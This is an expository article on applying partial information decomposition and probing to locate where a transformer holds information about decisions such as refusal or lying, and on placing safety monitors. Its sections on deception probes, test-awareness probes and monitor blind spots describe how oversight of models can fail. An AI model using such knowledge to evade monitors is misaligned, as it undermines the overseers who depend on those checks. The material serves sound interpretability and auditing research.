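# Where information about a model's decision resides: information decomposition across token positions and layers

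## What does it mean for information about a decision to be somewhere in a transformer?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Almost all current models are transformers, networks that turn each piece of text into a long list of numbers and then revise these lists layer by layer. Some of a model's output amounts to a decision, such as whether to refuse a request or whether to lie. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, look for the numbers behind a decision, and people naturally want to know where those numbers are. Partial information decomposition, a branch of information theory, provides exact terms for the possible answers. It splits the information that several variables provide about another variable into information they share, information only one of them has, and information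 available only when they are combined.

### Positions, layers and cells

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A token's position is its place in the sequence. The prompt and the reply form one sequence, so the first token of the reply takes the next position after the prompt.

A transformer keeps one vector at each token position, and each layer changes it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses $x_i^l$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$. These vectors form a grid, with positions running from left to right and layers from bottom to top. Each cell is the activation at one position after one layer. A 200-token prompt in a model with 32 layers fills 6,400 cells, and in a large model each cell contains thousands of numbers.

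Layers add to the vector instead of replacing it:

$$x_i^l = x_i^{l-1} + \text{attention}(x_1^{l-1},\dots,x_i^{l-1}) + \text{feed-forward}$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added. Whatever a layer adds stays unless a later layer deletes it, so if a cell contains some information, the cells above it at the same position will usually contain it too.

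The feed-forward term works on one position at a time, while attention moves content between positions. For position $i$, an attention head gives a weight to each position up to and including $i$, takes a weighted sum of the (transformed) vectors there, and adds the result at $i$. Later positions get no weight, so content only moves forward through the text. A word at position 150 can change the cells at position 150 and later, but the cells at position 149 can contain no information about it beyond what could be predicted from the earlier text. The model uses only the top cell at the last position to pick the next token, so anything that affects the choice has to reach that cell.

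Some newer models complicate the grid. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a model whose residual stream has four parallel branches and in which only one layer in four uses attention. The other three keep a fixed-size summary of the text so far and update it at each position. Content still moves only forward, but some of it moves through this summary, which is outside the residual stream, so a search through the cells would miss it.

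### Measuring information in bits

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a decision $D$ whose outcomes have probabilities $p(d)$, it is

$$H(D) = -\sum_d p(d)\log_2 p(d).$$

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing another variable $X$ lowers that uncertainty: $I(X;D) = H(D) - H(D|X)$.

Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 requests. For an observer who knows only this, each request has an even chance of refusal, and the entropy of the decision is 1 bit. The observer then reads one number from one cell and notes whether it is high or low. It is high for 40 of the 50 refusals and 10 of the 50 compliances, so the chance of refusal is 80% after a high reading and 20% after a low one. In both cases the remaining entropy is $-0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2 \approx 0.72$ bits. The reading therefore carries about 0.28 bits about the decision, which is little more than a quarter of the original uncertainty,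 even though a guess based on it would be right 80% of the time.

These figures depend on the set of requests as well as on the model. If the model refuses one request in a hundred, the entropy of the decision is only 0.08 bits, and no cell can carry more information about the decision than that.

*Before the Choice* (2026), a paper on how models represent what they are about to do, points out that in a deterministic model the complete input determines every later activation, so the hidden states hold no information that the input lacked. If the model also picks its output tokens deterministically, the whole bottom row of the grid already determines the decision. The layers change where the information is and how easily it can be extracted. A claim about location therefore has to name a cell or group of cells, and in practice also the method used to extract the information, since a simple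 classifier may fail where a more powerful one succeeds.

### Information about what?

A claim also has to name its target, the variable that the information is about. Safety research uses at least three kinds of target, and the meaning of "the model knows this is harmful" can shift between them.

Harmfulness is a label that people or another model assign to a request based on its text, so it doesn't depend on what the model does next. Refusal is a property of the model's output. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) approximates it at the last prompt position by summing the probabilities of the tokens that usually open a refusal. Deception depends on both the reply and its circumstances. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) tests detectors on pairs of conversations with identical questions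 and answers, where one answer is a lie only because of the situation described in the system prompt (the operator's opening instructions).

Information about whether a request is harmful and information about whether the model will refuse it can be at different token positions and layers. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that activations at the last token of the user's instruction cluster by whether the request is harmful, while activations at the end of the whole prompt, after some formatting tokens, cluster by whether the model refuses. In the multilingual model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), harmful and harmless requests are furthest apart at layer 9, while the change that accompanies refusal is largest in the late layers.

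The obvious place to look for deception is the reply, whose token positions do not exist until the model starts writing. Bajwa and Poesio gave their deception detector only the reply tokens, 7 out of 56 in one training example. Their test of high-stakes awareness used every speaker's words, because the stakes belong to the whole situation. The experimenters chose these positions based on what the labels mean, so the choice is not evidence about where the model stores information. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) also leaves out the last five tokens of each reply, so the detector gets "The blue whale is the..." without the word that would make the sentence true or false. This changes the detector's target from a false statement to the intention of making one.

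Ordinary test sets don't show these differences. If a model refuses every harmful request in the set and no harmless one, the two labels coincide, and every cell carries exactly as much information about one as about the other. Distinguishing them requires examples where the labels differ, so Zhao and colleagues also collected harmful requests that the model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused.

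### Four arrangements

Information about the target can be distributed across the cells in several ways. Suppose a system prompt contains a one-digit access code, 0 or 1, and the user types a digit. The model releases a file if the two match and refuses otherwise. Both digits are random and independent, so the decision has an entropy of 1 bit.

At the bottom of the grid, the cell with the stored digit gives no information about the decision, because the user is as likely to match it as to miss it. The cell with the typed digit gives none either. Together the two cells determine the decision, so at this layer the information is recoverable only jointly. A few layers up, an attention head copies the stored digit to the position of the typed one, and a feed-forward block compares them. At that layer a single cell holds the whole bit. Further heads then copy the result to later positions, including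 the last, where the refusal has to begin, so several cells now hold it. The position of the stored digit doesn't receive the result at any layer, because it comes before the typed digit.

The remaining arrangement needs a decision with more possible outcomes. If the prompt also determines whether the reply will be in English or French, the target has four equally likely outcomes and 2 bits of entropy. When one cell holds the verdict and another holds the language, each supplies 1 bit about a different part of the decision.

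| Arrangement | What one of these cells reveals alone | What is left after erasing one of them |
|---|---|---|
| One cell holds it | Everything | Nothing |
| Several cells hold copies | Everything | Everything |
| Several cells hold different parts | One part | The other parts |
| Only the combination gives it | Nothing | Nothing |

"Distributed" is the usual word for each of the last three rows, though they have little in common. Erasing one cell loses none of the information in the first case, part of it in the second and all of it in the third. *Distributed Representation*, a 1989 philosophy dissertation, noted that researchers' accounts of distribution were as diverse as the places where they claimed to find it. It proposed yet another meaning, many contents superposed over the same space, which could happen inside a single cell. *Distributed representations of prediction error signals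 across the cortical hierarchy are synergistic* starts from the same ambiguity in brain research, where many sites that carry information about a stimulus may be repeating one another or may provide extra information in combination.

*Greater than the parts*, a review of information decomposition, gives the example of our two eyes, where some information is available from either eye and some only from both together. Closing either eye leaves information about colour intact but removes the depth information that comes from comparing the two images. "Local" is no clearer a term than "distributed", because it covers both information that exists in only one part and information that exists complete in each of several parts, as Riedl and Rosas (2026) note in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*.

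Real cells will seldom fit a single row of the table. Two cells can share some information about a refusal, hold some separately, and provide more when read together, so it is useful to measure how many bits fall into each category.

### Present is not the same as used

All of this concerns what an outside observer could learn from a cell, which may differ from what the model uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction one of its five principles for the field and cites a parallel from human vision. An object's category can be decoded from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those representations predict how people categorise the object.

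We should expect a transformer to carry unused information, because its residual stream keeps whatever no layer removes. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed models a picture and asked for a one-word answer to a question such as whether it contained a blue sphere. The answer needs only one bit, but simple classifiers could recover the sphere's material, the number of other objects in the scene, and much else that nobody had asked about from the residual stream, in most cases almost perfectly.

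Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the information a probe uses also affects the model's answer. Their probe, a small classifier trained to predict a target from activations, could tell whether a model would answer "True" or "False" when told to deceive. They split the activation into many separate features and removed some of them. Removing features that both the probe and the model's answer were sensitive to flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The features that mattered mainly to the probe therefore had some effect on the answer, but most of what the probe relied on had little, at least in this one model and on true-or-false questions.

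Where a model uses information can also differ from where a probe finds it. Bajwa and Poesio compared the layer where a probe detects a behaviour best with the layer where pushing the activations changes the behaviour most. The second layer could be much earlier than the first, so the model may already have acted on the information by the layer where it is easiest to read.

### What an auditor would do with the answer

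Anyone checking whether a model is safe to deploy has to decide where to put a monitor. If the relevant information is copied to several places, a monitor at any of them will do. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes for detecting requests to help with cyberattacks, work that informed monitors Google has since deployed. The probes read activations from one middle layer at every position, so a long prompt produces thousands of readings that must be combined into one score. Averaging dilutes the signal when the harmful content fills a small part of a long prompt, because ten harmful tokens among ten thousand make up only a thousandth of the average. One remedy in the paper is to keep only the highest reading, which works if the activations at a single position are enough to identify the attack. If identifying it requires combining information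 from several positions, neither the average nor the highest of the separate readings will reveal it.

Someone who wants to remove a capability or a bad tendency from a model needs to know whether deleting information in one place is enough. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice, whose brains prepare a movement in both hemispheres. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity pattern soon recovered, with help from the other. When they silenced both, the pattern did not recover by the end of the delay before the movement. Testing only one side could have led them to conclude that the area did not matter. Similarly, when a researcher switches off attention heads in a language model, later components can partly compensate.

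The hardest judgement is whether a clean reading is reassuring. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that when a probe finds nothing, the information may be absent or the probe may be too weak. A clean reading can also mislead because of where the probe is placed. In the access-code example, no probe at the position of the stored digit would do better than chance, however powerful, although the model uses that digit every time. A monitor may also read the wrong target. For example, a harmful request that the model is about to accept can look harmless at the end of the prompt but harmful a few tokens earlier.

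## How does information decomposition separate shared, unique and joint information?

Let the target $Y$ be a model's decision, and let the sources be two cells, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Mutual information measures how much information each cell alone provides about the decision, and how much the two provide together. Partial information decomposition splits these three amounts into four parts: the redundant information $R$ that both cells provide, the unique information $U_1$ that only $X_1$ provides, the unique information $U_2$ that only $X_2$ provides, and the synergistic information $S$ that is available only from both cells together.

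### Three equations and four unknowns

A cell's own information consists of the redundant part and that cell's unique part. The joint information consists of all four parts:

$$I(Y;X_1) = R + U_1$$

$$I(Y;X_2) = R + U_2$$

$$I(Y;X_1,X_2) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$

Three equations cannot determine four unknowns. The theory needs a definition of one part, and the other three then follow by subtraction.

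Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third cancels both unique parts:

$$R - S = I(Y;X_1) + I(Y;X_2) - I(Y;X_1,X_2)$$

Every definition that obeys the three equations gives the same value for redundancy minus synergy, so a researcher can calculate this difference without choosing a definition. A positive value means there is more redundancy than synergy, but it doesn't show how much there is of either. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010), which introduced the framework, gives an example with half a bit of each, where the difference is zero, as it would be if there were neither.

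The equations also give the amount of information lost when a cell is erased. Erasing $X_1$ leaves $I(Y;X_2)$, so the loss is $U_1 + S$. This total is the same under every definition, though the split between unique and synergistic information can vary.

In extreme cases no definition is needed, provided that none of the parts may be negative. In the access-code example, the stored digit and the typed digit each provide 0 bits about whether the model releases the file, and together they provide 1. The redundant and unique parts must then all be zero, and the whole bit is synergistic. If two cells hold perfect copies of the decision, all three amounts are 1 bit and the only solution is $R = 1$. Between these extremes, the equations confine redundancy to a range. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, prove these bounds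 for any decomposition without negative parts:

$$I(Y;X_1) + I(Y;X_2) - I(Y;X_1,X_2) \;\le\; R \;\le\; \min\{I(Y;X_1),\, I(Y;X_2)\}$$

When two cells provide 1 bit each and 2 bits together, their redundancy could be anything from 0 to 1 bit.

### Three definitions

Williams and Beer define redundancy. They observe that two sources can provide the same average amount of information while being informative about different outcomes, as when one cell is mainly good at identifying refusals and another at identifying compliances. They therefore measure the information a source provides about each outcome $y$ separately:

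$$I(Y{=}y;X) = \sum_x p(x|y)\,\log_2\frac{p(y|x)}{p(y)}$$

This "specific information" is the average amount by which seeing $X$ makes the outcome $y$ less surprising, in the cases where $y$ occurs. For each outcome they take the smaller of the two sources' values, then average over outcomes:

$$I_{\min} = \sum_y p(y)\,\min_i I(Y{=}y;X_i)$$

Minimum mutual information (MMI) defines redundancy as the smaller of the two total mutual informations, $R = \min\{I(Y;X_1), I(Y;X_2)\}$, without comparing them outcome by outcome. This is the largest redundancy possible if no part can be negative. *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing* (Barrett, 2014) introduced MMI for jointly Gaussian variables.

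*Quantifying unique information* (Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2013) starts with a practical test for unique information. In the test, an agent chooses an action and receives a reward that depends on the action and on $Y$. $X_1$ has unique information if and only if there is at least one such problem in which an agent who sees $X_1$ can expect a higher reward than one who sees $X_2$.

A theorem by the statistician David Blackwell removes the need to check every possible decision problem. In the form given by *On extractable shared information* (2017), $X_1$ has no advantage over $X_2$ in any problem exactly when someone holding only $X_2$ could randomly garble it to obtain a variable with the same statistical relation to $Y$ as $X_1$ has.

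The test gives a yes or no, not a number of bits. To get a number, Bertschinger and colleagues note that it depends only on how each source relates to the target, and not on how the sources relate to each other. They require the amount of unique information to have the same property. They then consider every joint distribution $Q$ that preserves the observed relation between $Y$ and $X_1$ and the observed relation between $Y$ and $X_2$. They call this set $\Delta_P$ and define

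$$U_1 = \min_{Q \in \Delta_P} I_Q(Y;X_1|X_2).$$

The quantity on the right is the information $X_1$ adds once $X_2$ is known, which equals $U_1 + S$ by the equations above. Since $U_1$ is the same for every distribution in the set, minimising this quantity means minimising the synergy $S$. *Properties of Unique Information* (2019) accordingly describes the solutions as distributions with zero synergy about the target.

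Other definitions, including $I_{\min}$ and MMI, also depend only on how each source relates to the target. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that among continuous definitions of this kind whose parts are never negative, theirs always gives the least redundancy and the most unique information. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) applies their definition to successive steps of a language model's written reasoning to detect steps that repeat earlier ones.

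### An example where they agree

Suppose a model refuses a request only if it is about a dangerous pathogen and asks for instructions. One cell records whether the request is about a dangerous pathogen ($X_1$), and another records whether it asks for instructions ($X_2$). The two variables are independent, and each is true half the time. The decision is then $Y = X_1 \text{ AND } X_2$.

The model refuses a quarter of requests, so the entropy of the decision is 0.811 bits. When $X_1$ is 0, the model always complies. When $X_1$ is 1, it refuses half the time, and one bit of uncertainty remains. On average, knowing $X_1$ leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty, so $X_1$ provides 0.311 bits of information about the decision. $X_2$ also provides 0.311 bits, and the two cells together provide all 0.811.

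MMI gives a redundancy of 0.311 bits directly. Calculating $I_{\min}$ requires treating each outcome separately. In every refusal $X_1$ is 1, which raises the probability of refusal from 1/4 to 1/2, providing 1 bit. In two-thirds of compliances $X_1$ is 0, which raises the probability of compliance from 3/4 to 1. In the other third $X_1$ is 1, which lowers that probability to 1/2. The average information about compliance is therefore $\tfrac{2}{3}\log_2\tfrac{4}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\log_2\tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.082$ bits. $X_2$ provides the same amount of information about each outcome as $X_1$, so taking the minimum changes nothing, and $I_{\min}$ is $\tfrac{1}{4}(1) + \tfrac{3}{4}(0.082) \approx 0.311$ bits.

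The definition of Bertschinger and colleagues can be applied here without optimisation, because the two cells have the same statistical relation to the decision. Neither cell can be more useful than the other in any decision problem, so both unique parts are zero. All three definitions therefore give 0.311 bits of redundancy, zero unique information and 0.5 bits of synergy.

Two independent cells can share information about the output. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering unique information*, defend this result with the case where both values are 0, in which an observer of either one can deduce that the output is 0. Positive redundancy therefore doesn't show that one cell was copied from the other, or that both received their content from a common place.

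### An example where they disagree

In the prompt that determines both the verdict and the language of the reply, one cell holds the verdict and another holds the language. The target is the pair $Y = (X_1, X_2)$. Each cell provides 1 bit about $Y$, and together they provide 2.

MMI gives a redundancy of 1 bit because each cell alone provides 1 bit about the outcome, and MMI takes the minimum. $I_{\min}$ also gives 1 bit, because seeing either cell always raises the probability of the actual outcome from 1/4 to 1/2. By subtraction, neither cell has unique information, and the remaining bit is synergistic.

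Bertschinger and colleagues' definition gives the opposite result. Because the target contains both variables, fixing how each one relates to the target fixes the whole joint distribution. The set $\Delta_P$ therefore has only one member, and the minimum is $I(Y;X_1|X_2) = 1$ bit. Each cell has 1 bit of unique information, and redundancy and synergy are both zero. (The paper's table of examples lists 1 bit of synergy for this case, but its proposition on such targets gives zero, as do the three equations.) The decision-theoretic reason is that someone who has to bet on the language will always win after seeing one cell and will do no better than chance after seeing the other.

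An auditor using $I_{\min}$ or MMI would report that the cells duplicate a bit, while one using the third definition would report no duplication. $I_{\min}$ and MMI have the amount right, since 1 bit survives when either cell is erased, but which bit survives depends on which cell was erased. A refusal monitor moved from one cell to the other because of this "redundancy" would stop working.

*A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) had already argued that $I_{\min}$ does not fully capture redundancy. In Matthias and colleagues' summary of the objection, $I_{\min}$ treats sources that provide the same amount of information as if they provided the same information. To fix this, the paper proposed the identity property, which requires that when the target consists of the two sources together, their redundancy equals the mutual information between them, which is zero if they are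 independent.

### The weaker source under MMI

MMI has a further consequence that follows directly from its formula. Suppose $X_1$ provides no more information than $X_2$. Then $R = I(Y;X_1)$, and

$$U_1 = I(Y;X_1) - R = 0.$$

Under MMI, the weaker source by definition never has any unique information, and if the sources are equally strong, neither does. The stronger source's unique information is how much more information it has than the weaker one, and whatever the weaker source adds to the stronger one counts as synergy. A study that uses MMI therefore can't show that two cells each have unique information.

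This is correct when the target is a single number and all the variables are jointly Gaussian. Barrett proves that in this case, every definition based only on how each source relates to the target reduces to MMI. Adding noise to the stronger source can always reproduce the weaker source's relation to the target, so by Blackwell's criterion the weaker source has no unique information. The proof does not cover a choice between refusing and complying, because that choice is not a Gaussian variable.

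All three definitions can give different results even for a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a model refuses half of all requests. One cell signals refusal in half of the refusals and never otherwise. Another signals compliance in half of the compliances and never otherwise. Each provides 0.311 bits about the decision, and together they provide 0.5. Only the first can make an observer certain of a refusal, and only the second can make an observer certain of compliance, so neither is a garbling of the other.

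| Target | Definition | Redundant | Unique to each cell | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal if both conditions hold | All three | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Verdict and language | Williams and Beer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Verdict and language | MMI | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Verdict and language | Bertschinger and colleagues | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Refusal, with two alarms | Williams and Beer | 0.208 | 0.104 | 0.085 |
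| Refusal, with two alarms | MMI | 0.311 | 0 | 0.189 |
| Refusal, with two alarms | Bertschinger and colleagues | 0.123 | 0.189 | 0 |

In every row for the two alarms, redundancy minus synergy is 0.123 bits, as the identity requires. The definitions differ only in how much they add to both redundancy and synergy.

### More than two sources

With three sources, the categories "redundant", "unique" and "synergistic" are no longer enough. Suppose the model in the access-code example has copied the stored digit, so that cells $A$ and $B$ both hold it, while cell $C$ holds the typed digit. No single cell provides any information about whether the two digits match, but $A$ and $C$ together determine the answer, and so do $B$ and $C$. This bit of information is synergistic because getting it takes two cells, and also redundant because either pair provides it.

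Williams and Beer handle such cases by listing, for each part, the smallest groups of sources that provide it. The bit in this example belongs to the part $\{A,C\}\{B,C\}$. A list cannot include one group that contains another, because the information $A$ shares with the pair $\{A,B\}$ is all the information $A$ provides. A list that meets this condition is an antichain.

The parts form a lattice, ordered from the easiest information to obtain to the hardest. The bottom holds the information that every source provides on its own, and the top holds the information that requires all the sources at once. The redundancy at any point includes everything below it. Möbius inversion finds the part that belongs to each point itself by working up from the bottom and subtracting the parts already found below that point. For two sources, this is the same subtraction as before.

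Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, who uses the same lattice to decompose causal effects, gives its size for two, three and four sources as 4, 18 and 166. The number of parts is always two less than a Dedekind number, one of a sequence that grows faster than exponentially. Mutual information supplies only one equation for each group of sources, $2^n - 1$ in all, so the definition has to do more and more of the work:

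| Sources | Equations from mutual information | Parts to determine |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 18 |
| 4 | 15 | 166 |
| 5 | 31 | 7,579 |

Williams and Beer put the number of parts for eight sources above $5 \times 10^{22}$. Even a short prompt has thousands of cells, so writing out the full decomposition over them is infeasible.

One way to avoid this problem, suggested by Bertschinger and colleagues, is to return to two sources by comparing a single source with all the others taken as a group. For a transformer, this would measure what one cell provides that no combination of the other cells does. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that this amount can't rise as more cells join the group, so a cell with no unique information relative to a few others also has none relative to the rest of the model.

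### Why no definition has every desirable property

Several theorems rule out a definition that avoids all these problems. Rauh and colleagues proved that no decomposition on the lattice can satisfy Williams and Beer's axioms for redundancy, have only nonnegative parts and have the identity property all at once.

Their counterexample has three sources. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent fair bits, and $X_3$ is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The target is all three together. Since any two of the bits determine the third, the target contains 2 bits of information.

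1. Any two of the sources are independent, and the target is just a relabelling of those two. By the identity property, they share nothing about it.
2. Each source does share information with the other two taken as a pair, because the pair determines it. By the identity property again, this amounts to 1 bit.
3. There are three such combinations, and nothing below them in the lattice to subtract, so they form three separate parts of 1 bit each.
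4. Three bits don't fit into a total of two, so some other part must be $-1$ bit or lower.

Matthias and colleagues tightened this result. They prove that no decomposition for $n \ge 3$ sources can have all three of these properties: its parts are never negative, two independent sources have zero redundancy about a target that consists of just those two, and relabelling the values of a variable changes nothing (re-encoding invariance). Rauh and colleagues had relied on re-encoding invariance without listing it as an assumption. The theorem doesn't extend to two sources, where Bertschinger and colleagues' definition has all three properties.

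The main theorem of Matthias and colleagues does apply to two sources, and it uses only properties that ordinary mutual information has. It states that for every $n \ge 2$, no decomposition can combine non-negative parts, re-encoding invariance and the target chain rule. The chain rule concerns targets with two components. The redundancy about the whole should equal the redundancy about one component plus the redundancy about the other once the first is known:

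$$R(Y_1,Y_2) = R(Y_1) + R(Y_2|Y_1)$$

For the proof, let $X_1$ be the stored digit in the access-code example, $X_2$ the typed digit, and $Z$ the verdict, which depends on whether they match. The target consists of the stored digit and the verdict.

The typed digit provides no information about the stored digit, so the two sources share none about it. Once the stored digit is known, $X_1$ provides no more information about the verdict, so the sources again share none. The total redundancy is 0 bits.

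If we take the verdict first, the shared information about it is zero, because neither digit alone provides any. Once the verdict is known, either digit reveals the stored one, because $X_1$ is the stored digit and $X_2$ either equals it or is its opposite. Both sources provide that whole bit, so the total redundancy is 1 bit. The order of a target's components should make no difference, yet it has changed the total redundancy from 0 to 1 bit.

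These are the same two answers that follow from the definitions for the verdict and the language, because the target in the proof is the two-bit example in another form. Knowing the stored digit and whether the typed one matches it is equivalent to knowing both digits.

The contradiction also holds under weaker assumptions. Matthias and colleagues show that it requires re-encoding invariance only for swaps of the target's components. Instead of non-negativity, it requires only that a source with no information about the target shares none, and that two sources which each determine the target share all of it. Any two of the original three properties are compatible, so a definition needs to drop only one.

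### What to give up

None of the three definitions above satisfies the chain rule. Under Bertschinger and colleagues' definition, the two cells in the AND example share 0.311 bits about whether the model refuses. If the target is instead the pair of conditions behind the refusal, they share nothing, even though that pair determines whether the model refuses. Rauh and colleagues use this example to show that enlarging a target can turn shared information into unique information. A finding of redundancy therefore holds only for the exact target the researcher chose.

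Another option is to allow negative parts, which Matthias and colleagues defend for a definition based on what two observers both know. Suppose both digits are 0, and one observer sees the stored digit while the other sees the typed one. Both know that at least one digit is 0. This leaves three equally likely pairs, and only the one that occurred, (0, 0), is a match. The shared knowledge lowers the probability of the true verdict from 1/2 to 1/3, so it is misleading, and the redundancy is negative, at $\log_2\tfrac{2}{3} \approx -0.585$ bits. Under the same definition, two independent bits share 0.415 bits about the pair they form, a third answer besides the 0 and 1 above.

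Giving up re-encoding invariance is harder to justify. Matthias and colleagues compare it to being confident about tomorrow's temperature in Celsius and unsure about it in Fahrenheit. They also object to proposals to abandon the equations that tie the parts to mutual information, because the result would no longer be a decomposition of it.

Gottwald and Braun (2024), in *On the Structure of Information*, reject the idea behind those equations. They argue that amounts of information do not overlap or add up like parts of a whole, and that what a source contributes depends on what the observer already knows. They define redundancy as the information in what is common knowledge between the observers, and they do not obtain any term by subtraction. In the AND example, their redundancy is 0 instead of the agreed 0.311, because there is no fact about the two conditions that both observers can always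 know, and know each other to know.

### Choosing a definition by purpose

The usual reply to these theorems is that the right definition depends on the question. Riedl and Rosas conclude that no definition is universally preferable and that researchers should choose one according to their field, data and problem. Matthias and colleagues likewise accept that it may be worth giving up a formal property for a definition with a convincing practical meaning.

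The definition of Bertschinger and colleagues best suits an auditor who wants to know whether a monitor at one cell could replace a monitor at another in every use, because zero unique information means exactly that. MMI is much easier to calculate and works well as an upper limit on shared information. A small value means there is little duplication under any definition without negative parts, but the cells may still hold different information when the value is large.

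Sometimes the choice of definition makes little difference, because the lower limit on redundancy is high. Suppose a model refuses half of all requests and two cells each provide 0.8 bits about whether it will refuse. Together they can't provide more than 1 bit, the entropy of the decision, so at least 0.6 bits must be redundant under every definition that doesn't allow negative parts. Two cells that each predict a yes-or-no decision very well must share most of their information about it, wherever they are in the model.

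## What does a probe at one position and layer measure?

We knew the probabilities in the examples so far. A real cell contains thousands of numbers, and nobody knows how each possible combination relates to the decision. Researchers therefore train a probe to predict the decision from those numbers, and treat how well it predicts as a measure of the information about the decision in the cell.

### From a probe's loss to bits

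To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on many labelled inputs and each time saves the vector $x$ from one cell, such as the last prompt position after layer 15. The usual probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability:

$$q(\text{refuse}\mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and constant $b$ to reduce the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log_2 q(y|x)$ over the examples, where $y$ is the true label. A probe can memorise its training examples, so the researcher measures the final loss $L$ on new ones.

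Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, connect this loss to mutual information. The expected loss equals the true remaining uncertainty $H(Y|X)$ plus a penalty for the gap between the probe's probabilities and the correct ones. The penalty is never negative, so

$$I(Y;X) \;\ge\; H(Y) - L.$$

If a model refuses half of all requests and the probe's loss is 0.3 bits, the cell contains at least 0.7 bits about refusal. It may contain more in a form the probe can't use. A probe that is often confident and wrong can have a loss above 1 bit, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative.

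Subtracting one lower bound from another does not give a bound on the difference. Pimentel and colleagues trained probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages from the vectors of BERT, an early transformer. The loss for Basque was 0.36 bits, compared with 0.29 for a simpler system that gives each word the same vector in every context. BERT's vectors cannot contain less information, because they also identify the word, so the difference must come from the probes. For the same reason, a better probe score at layer 15 than at layer 20 doesn't show that layer 15 contains more mutual information.

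### Control tasks

The best probe for estimating mutual information is the one with the lowest loss, however complex it is. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) warned against complex probes, because a powerful one may learn the task itself instead of showing what the model has learned.

Hewitt and Liang used a control task to test how well probes can memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag out of 45, and trained probes to predict the tag from the vectors of ELMo, an older language model that is not a transformer. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which tag. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. A small neural network was hardly better on parts of speech, at 97.3%, but far better at memorising the random tags, at 92.8%. Hewitt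 and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity, and they prefer probes with high selectivity.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). This may be because the first layer makes the word easier to identify, which helps with both the real task and the control task.

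Pimentel and colleagues reply that, in terms of information, learning a task from a representation is the same as extracting what the representation encodes. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that random labels isolate the probe's own contribution. A vector that identifies a word also determines that word's random tag, so the vector also contains the information needed for the control task. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, keep the concern about complexity but measure it by counting the bits needed to transmit the labels and the probe together, so a probe that has to store a long list of words gets a worse score.

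None of these replies removes the need for a control. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, applied the idea to probes for whether a model registers that it is being tested. Such a probe is the difference between the average activations on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that look like ordinary use. Noël wrapped identical tasks in 36 combinations of wordings. Probes made from the same wording but different tasks were almost identical (cosine similarity 0.9995), while probes made from different wordings had a similarity of only 0.37. Across four sizes of one model, the correlation between probe score and size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the wording. The test set was also flawed, because its test items were synthetic multiple-choice questions and its ordinary items were real user requests. A direction that carried no information about testing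 could still achieve a substantial part of the published scores. Such a score does contain information, but much of it is about the format of the text.

### A reader with no limits

Taken to its limit, the advice to use the best possible probe calls for a probe that can compute anything. Each whole layer (all the cells in one row of the grid) is a function of the layer below, so by the data-processing inequality, its mutual information with a label on the input cannot increase with depth.

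It almost certainly never falls either. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with random starting weights and ordinary training, two different prompts have zero probability of producing the same vector at the last position. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and smooth activation functions. In billions of comparisons on six real models, they found no two prompts with the same vector.

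A model cut off after any of its layers is still a transformer, so the argument also covers intermediate layers, and every cell above the first attention layer identifies the entire text up to its position. In the access-code example, the cell at the typed digit holds the full bit about the verdict from the first layer onwards, even if the head that fetches the stored digit for the comparison acts much later. An unlimited reader would find the same information at every layer of a position, so it could not single out one layer as holding the decision.

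Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm recovers the input text exactly, but it needs the vectors at all positions. They leave efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that recovery has a single correct answer, which is difficult to compute.

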